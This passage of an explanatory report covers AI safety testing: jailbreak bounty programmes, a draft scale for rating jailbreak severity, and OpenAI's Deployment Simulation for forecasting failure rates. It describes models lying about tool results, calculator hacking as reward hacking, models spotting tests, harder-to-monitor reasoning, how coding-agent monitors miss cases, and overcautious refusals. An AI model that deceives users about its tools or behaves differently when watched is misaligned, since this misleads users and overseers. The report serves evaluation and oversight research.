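Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, found a different jailbreak. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury Secretary about it. On 12 June, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

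Anthropic called the Amazon finding an edge case that involved only routine defensive security work. If so, the report that led to the model's worldwide withdrawal described a partial jailbreak, the kind Willison thought the earlier contests undervalued. A bounty limited to universal jailbreaks might have paid nothing for it.

Anthropic quickly trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though the classifier also flags more harmless requests during everyday programming. The 99% figure applies to one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier blocks others.

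### What happens to a report

A bounty's rules determine which reports count. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the rules in force from March 2026. Accepted applicants get free access to a copy of the newest model with its classifiers. Only jailbreaks that get the model to answer a private list of harmful biological questions qualify, and Anthropic alone decides the payment.

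Participants also sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say they took part, but they need permission to describe any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has fixed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many reports the programme receives or how quickly the company deals with them, unless it publishes the figures. The rules page doesn't promise testers protection from legal action, although the agreement might.

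After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic said that the industry had no consistent way to judge how serious a reported jailbreak is, according to Quartz (2026). It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. In July 2026 it published a draft of the scale and opened a HackerOne programme for reports about Fable 5.

The draft by Anthropic rates a jailbreak on four scales and adds up the scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical):

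- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- breadth, or how many different attacks the same technique helps with;
- ease of weaponization, or how little work and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational. Reviewers may raise the final level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they cannot lower it.

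The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak on a present-day model would be rated zero, even though the model does the same thing, because every security scanner can now detect the flaw. A developer who follows this scale will therefore need to re-rate old reports as public tools improve.

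The scoring of secrecy is harder to defend. A technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero. The zero makes sense if nobody else will find the technique, but Anthropic recently argued that when one AI model finds a software bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that this is one reason the company will publish serious flaws it finds in other people's software after 30 days instead of 90, starting in January 2027. If the same is true of jailbreaks, which people also search for with automated tools, keeping one confidential gives less protection than a score of zero implies.

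Anthropic gives other companies 30 days before it publishes their flaws, but people who find flaws in its own safeguards may have to keep them secret indefinitely. Some difference between the two policies makes sense, because publishing a software bug prompts users to install the repair, and chatbot users have nothing to install. But a published account would let rival developers check whether they have the same weakness.

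### Failures that no bounty pays for

The rewards in these programmes direct people towards harms that the company has already listed. The standing programme's list covers only biology, so a jailbreak that produces instructions for fraud earns nothing there. Some of the failures in earlier sections weren't jailbreaks. Nobody was attacking ChatGPT when it praised a plan to stop taking medication, or the model whose advice changed because of patients' typing errors. Bounty hunters have no reason to write like these users, and few of these users would think of bad advice as a flaw that someone might pay them to report.

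The choice of testers narrows the search further. Anthropic picked its first group for their available time, experience and ethical judgement, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that these testers represent only some of the people who might attack the system.

A bounty task also pays for only one type of error. *Beat the Machine* had a separate task for harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged, but the Fable 5 programme asks only for jailbreaks. Anthropic accepts that its classifiers block some legitimate requests as a precaution. It calls this band of requests a "safety margin", and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. People can send comments on the safeguards by email.

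The Iraqi questions that Fable 5 refused as "cyber" risks may be an example of that cost. The model was available for only three days before the June shutdown, so Alseelawi and Aljumaily almost certainly tested it after Anthropic had installed the stricter classifier. Nobody has shown that the classifier caused the refusals, and users were already complaining that the first release was too restrictive. But if it did, a report from professional testers led to a repair that made the system worse for Iraqi Arabic speakers, and no finder had a financial reason to check.

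## How OpenAI's Deployment Simulation tested its forecasts

Bounties and contests show what people can find when they set out to break a system, but before a release a developer also needs to know how often ordinary users will meet a failure. OpenAI now tries to forecast this with Deployment Simulation, in which an unreleased model responds to conversations that people had with the previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared such forecasts with the rates OpenAI measured once the models were in use.

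### Replaying real conversations

The method works as follows:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, and keep each one with the conversation that led up to it.
2. Delete the old model's reply and everything after it.
3. Have the unreleased model write a new reply.
4. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and add any it finds to the list.
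5. Fix the grader's instructions for each kind of failure, count the failures, and record each share as the forecast.
6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Suppose a user spent three messages planning a holiday with GPT-5.2 and then asked for the total cost. GPT-5.4 receives the earlier messages, GPT-5.2's replies and the final question, and writes its own answer. The test therefore includes long conversations, but the new model writes none of the earlier replies. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

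Because the messages are a random sample of traffic, they can include kinds of input that nobody thought to test. If one kind makes up 1 in 10,000 messages, a sample of 200,000 would contain about 20 of them, and automated graders make it practical to check all 200,000 replies. The audit in step 4 is meant to catch unmeasured failures.

### Models, traffic and comparisons

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all Thinking versions, which reason before they reply. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from its own staff, ChatGPT Enterprise, the programming tool Codex and the API, which other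 companies' software uses to reach the models.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern content, such as hate, sexual material, help with violent crime, and replies that encourage delusions or emotional dependence. The other nine concern misalignment, mostly deception, such as misstating a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded each new reply. For the misalignment categories, it also read the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

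The researchers compared the simulation with two other ways of forecasting. One was Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI already reported with its releases. It uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and covers nine of the content categories. The other was to assume that each failure would be as common with the new model as with the old one.

### Forecasting the direction of change

The simulation and Challenging Prompts each forecast whether nine categories of failure would become more or less common in each of three releases, which gives 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 and Challenging Prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

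Three of the older test's six misses in those 13 cases concerned extremism. No model gave an extremist reply on that test, so it forecast no change each time, while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 cases out of 10 and the older test in 7. Still, a test that every model passes can't predict a change, and the simulation avoids that problem because its inputs come from current use.

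OpenAI already had the real rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which supplied nine of the 13 cases, so the team forecast only the four GPT-5.4 cases without seeing the outcome. The simulation got all four right, and Challenging Prompts got two. The simulation's only miss was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it forecast a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

### Forecasting the rate

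The simulation also forecasts how common each failure will be. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy because some failures are hundreds of times more common than others. A method that only distinguished common failures, such as invented facts, from rare ones, such as extremism, would also score well.

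The table gives eight of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
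| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the best evidence for the method. The rate tripled, and the simulation predicted it almost exactly. But for calculator hacking, a kind of deception described below, the forecast was 21 times too low.

To compare methods, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right:

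score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast share of failing replies, N is the number of real replies sampled, and K is the number of those that failed. A lower score is better. The simulation beat the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Three common failures largely determined the average. The simulation's gain on lying about tools about offset its loss on invented facts, and its error on calculator hacking made its average worse than that of the no-change assumption.

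OpenAI argues that the categories that matter most are those whose rates change a lot. The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Choosing categories this way favours the simulation, because "no change" is wrong by at least that factor in every one of them. Before a release, nobody knows which categories will change that much. But a forecast of no change can never warn of a rise, or of a kind of failure that the old model didn't have.

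The simulation forecast that rates in eight categories would change by a factor of at least 1.5 from those measured for GPT-5.2. Four did change that much in the forecast direction, and a fifth moved the right way by less. The other three, harassment, invented facts and calculator hacking, were forecast to become rarer but became more common. The simulation also missed a rise in replies that encourage emotional reliance, which became two and a half times as common. Errors like these are worse for users than false alarms because they make a model look safer than it is.

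The comparison with measured rates is a hard test because it combines the simulation's bias with the change between models. For the direction results, Williams and colleagues compared simulated rates for both models, so any bias that affects both equally cancels.

### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people ask the new model different things. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by also having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations with users. If the simulation were perfect, the replay would give the same rates as real use.

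In an invented example, a failure occurs in 40 of every 100,000 real replies from the new model. The simulation finds 12 per 100,000 when it replays the new model's conversations and 10 when it replays the old model's. The imperfect simulation lowers the forecast by a factor of 40/12, or 3.3, and the change in conversations lowers it by a factor of 12/10, or 1.2. Together they make the forecast a quarter of the real rate. In other cases, one error can raise the forecast while the other lowers it, so they partly cancel.

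For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the simulation. If it had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from what ChatGPT uses, a problem they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging, because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But the evidence comes from one release, and its users may not have changed their habits much. Williams and colleagues caution that the results provide little evidence about a model with very different abilities, which people might use in new ways.

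Rates also vary during a single model's deployment, and in the median category they changed more from week to week than from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain some of this. The team had drawn the old conversations from a long period, and concluded that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

### Revisions after the release

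Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, which they say was before its release. On 20 April, well after the release, they registered new forecasts from a more realistic version of the simulation. They write that nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the new forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcome. However, OpenAI couldn't have used them to decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's announcement calls the forecasts pre-registered and doesn't mention the update.

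The researchers tested whether chance could explain the simulation's lead over Challenging Prompts. They took the score differences for the nine categories and considered all 512 ways of giving each a plus or minus sign. With the forecasts from before the release, 69 of these combinations favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the real result did (p = 0.13), too many to rule out chance. With the updated forecasts, only 3 did (p = 0.006).

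The team then found a mistake that had made the older test look worse than it was. Correcting it raised the number to 24 (p = 0.047), but they say this result should not count as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look inaccurate. With the right figure, the simulation no longer appeared to beat that assumption. OpenAI gave up two favourable results by publishing these corrections, which is a reason to trust the remaining figures more.

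OpenAI also published some early forecasts at launch, including an estimate in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy. That implies about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because other safeguards would stop some violations. The later study measured 63 per 100,000. The two figures may come from different graders, but anyone can compare them, which is rarely possible with red-teaming results.

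In April, OpenAI used the method again in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), describing it as "still experimental", with estimates that were sometimes significantly biased. The simulation showed a rise in invented facts, but OpenAI thought that removing identifying details from the conversations might have caused false alarms. GPT-5.5 also appeared to do worse on hate in Challenging Prompts, but this was a false alarm caused by requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's rules allow.

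### Tests that resemble ordinary use

Replaying real conversations also helps with models that recognise tests and may behave better in them. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests, which included coding tasks, a mathematics competition and tests for scheming. Most of the conventional tests were recognisable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mislabelled were largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

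The researchers also measured how often the model reasoned about being overseen in its chain of thought. It did so in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the tests for scheming and for cheating on tasks. The rates in simulated conversations were much closer to the real rate. A simulation can therefore catch a model that misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is testing it, provided the grader recognises the misbehaviour.

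That condition may become harder to meet, because the graders for deception depend on the chain of thought, which may be the only evidence that a model chose to present a guess as a fact. OpenAI has since reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The news outlet Transformer reported that Tomek Korbak, a core contributor to the simulation study, was "deeply worried" by the trend. It added that Astra mentions that it is being tested much more often than its predecessor did, so tests that look like real use are becoming more valuable while their results become harder to grade.

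Replaying an agent's work with live tools could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast, such as deleting real files or leaking real data. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. This simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A second model, the judge, then saw a real and a simulated ending and had to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time with the simplest setup and 49.5% with all the aids, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both models were based on GPT-5.4, so the judge may have overlooked unrealistic details that a person would notice.

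### Calculator hacking

For unknown unknowns, it matters more whether a simulation can find a kind of failure that nobody was looking for. Williams and colleagues knew of one significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. They call this calculator hacking and treat it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A user who believes the model looked something up may trust the answer too much, and the reply contains no warning.

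When the team later ran the automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, the audit flagged the behaviour, so OpenAI could have found it before release. The old conversations didn't need to contain examples, because the new model produced the behaviour in response to ordinary messages. Earlier tests seem to have missed the behaviour because they had no score for it.

A single success in one case is weak evidence about what the method misses. Calculator hacking was also an easy case, since it was the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the releases studied. The team also had no independent list of new failures to check the audit against. It learned of failures in real traffic partly by auditing that traffic, so a kind of failure that automated auditors don't recognise would be missing from both the simulation's results and the list used to check them.

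For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds of misalignment. Assuming that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit would detect any that appeared at least ten times, the team could be 95% confident that none occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. A kind that occurred at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. It could still occur nearly 290 times a day on a service with 10 million daily messages.

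OpenAI has tested the second assumption on a related system, the monitor that watches its coding agents. In the test described in the *GPT-5.5 System Card*, OpenAI removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions and checked whether it still caught examples. The monitor rates severity from 0 to 4, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. Of the cases that would normally be rated 3, the weakened monitor rated 95% at 2 or higher but fewer than half at 3. So it usually detected misbehaviour that its instructions didn't describe, but most of these cases would not have reached a person. OpenAI says it is developing ways to pass on unusual cases with lower ratings.

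### How often tests miss failures

Williams and colleagues compare failure rates within categories, so a failure counts as forecast if the simulation produced similar ones, whether or not it reached the same kind of input. A direct measurement would sort failures from real use into those on kinds of input the tests never sampled and those that went unmeasured.

Their study also can't provide the starting list. It covers only part of one developer's traffic. The sample excluded attachments, so it would miss, for instance, a new failure that occurs mostly when people upload medical records. The search for new failures covered only misalignment, so it wasn't designed to find a new type of bad medical advice or needless refusal. The fixed list of 20 categories doesn't include flattery, the fault users noticed in the April 2025 update.

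OpenAI says its experiments also can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. With 10 million messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen about 50 times daily. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. OpenAI therefore presents the method as a complement to red teaming. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely and then correcting for the bias, but this requires some idea of which conversations those are.

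### Estimating the failures still unseen

Statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed without knowing what is missing. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation will show a new kind of failure is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of conversations sampled. If reviewers sort the failures in 100,000 conversations into kinds and nine kinds appear exactly once, the estimate is 9/100,000, or about 1 in 11,000.

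If each conversation shows at most one kind of failure, exactly nine conversations in the sample show a kind that is missing from the other 99,999. Any of the nine would have revealed a new kind of failure if it had come last, so the next conversation should have about a 9 in 100,000 chance of revealing one. Kinds seen hundreds of times don't enter the calculation, because removing one example would not make them unknown.

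At 10 million messages a day, the estimate implies about 900 failures daily of kinds absent from the sample. It doesn't show how many kinds there are or whether any are serious. Chance also affects the count of nine, and another sample of the same size could easily have given five or fourteen.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a piece of software to see whether it crashes. A week of fuzzing without a crash doesn't prove that the software is safe. Böhme compared the problem to that of ecologists counting insect species in a rainforest. They can't catch every insect, but they can estimate how many species they have yet to find from the number they have caught only once. In fuzzing, each input is like an insect, and its path through the code is like the insect's species.

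Böhme ran a widely used fuzzer on a library that reads images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths, 447 of which had occurred only once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was 447/63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred only once, and the chance was about 0.8 in a million. A tester could use this drop to decide when to stop. The time since the last discovery is a much worse guide, because it can change by a factor of thousands within seconds.

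A related formula estimates the total number of kinds by adding about f₁²/(2f₂) to the number found, where f₁ is the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. After 12 hours, fuzzing had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice, so the formula gave a total of 4,944 + 447²/140, or about 6,370. After a week, fuzzing had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The early estimate correctly showed that the search was unfinished, but it was about 18% too high.

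Lee and Böhme (2024) refined the Good–Turing estimate in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*. They worked out its exact bias and used a search program to find formulas whose average squared error was about 20% lower. The leading correction subtracts the number of kinds seen twice, divided by the number of possible pairs of conversations. If four kinds appeared twice in the example above, the correction would be 4 divided by about 5 billion, which is negligible beside 0.009%. For a developer with 100,000 conversations, the formula's bias matters much less than how the developer collected and sorted them.

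The estimate assumes that the next conversation comes from the same pool as the sample. Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's users use it in ways the sample left out, such as uploading files. The 0.009% then applies only to the other four-fifths. New kinds of failure could be just as rare among the excluded users or could occur in every conversation they have, and the sample is consistent with both. Böhme likewise notes that all such claims about fuzzing hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate.

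Language model failures are also harder to count than paths through code, which software records automatically. A grader has to notice each failure, and someone has to decide whether two failures are of the same kind. The estimate would have fallen to zero if reviewers had treated the nine rare failures as variations on three known ones, and would probably have risen if they had split common kinds into finer ones. A count of zero would not prove the model safe, because the grader might recognise only familiar failures.

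### Auditing with public conversations

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's traffic, so outsiders can't repeat its simulation. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Researchers gathered it between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write new final replies to about 100,000 of the conversations. They then compared the failure rates in 19 categories with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

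The old WildChat conversations were still useful for forecasting. Williams and colleagues report that for three of these models, WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. WildChat forecasts of which of two models would fail more often in a category were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Calculator hacking also appeared in GPT-5.1's replies to WildChat conversations about as often as in real use, so an outside auditor could have found it without access to OpenAI's data.

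Individual forecasts could still be far off. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to judge whether a new model is slightly safer than the last.

The WildChat conversations are also short and dated. About two-thirds have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories closest to the work of agents, such as lying about tools, than in the others. This is hard to reconcile with the 3.6-fold average error that Sheahan and Carroll give for all the misalignment categories, which include those six. A few extreme errors may dominate one average and not the other. Either way, WildChat contains little of the long, tool-based work people now give models.

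Outside auditors usually can't read a model's chain of thought. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. That category, in which the model presents something as certain when its reasoning shows doubt, is the closest to an unknown unknown.

Sheahan and Carroll also used the same public conversations to compare companies' models. They sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations about high-stakes misbehaviour, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Since WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests, Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall scores may partly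 reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, rather than rare and dangerous ones. They acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour other OpenAI models, though an older OpenAI grader gave nearly the same ranking.

An auditor who uses WildChat on another company's model can't check the forecasts without that company's private traffic. OpenAI measured the errors for its own models, which WildChat may suit unusually well because its conversations came from people using earlier OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll ask other developers to compare public data with their own traffic and publish the errors, which would give auditors a margin of error without releasing anyone's conversations.
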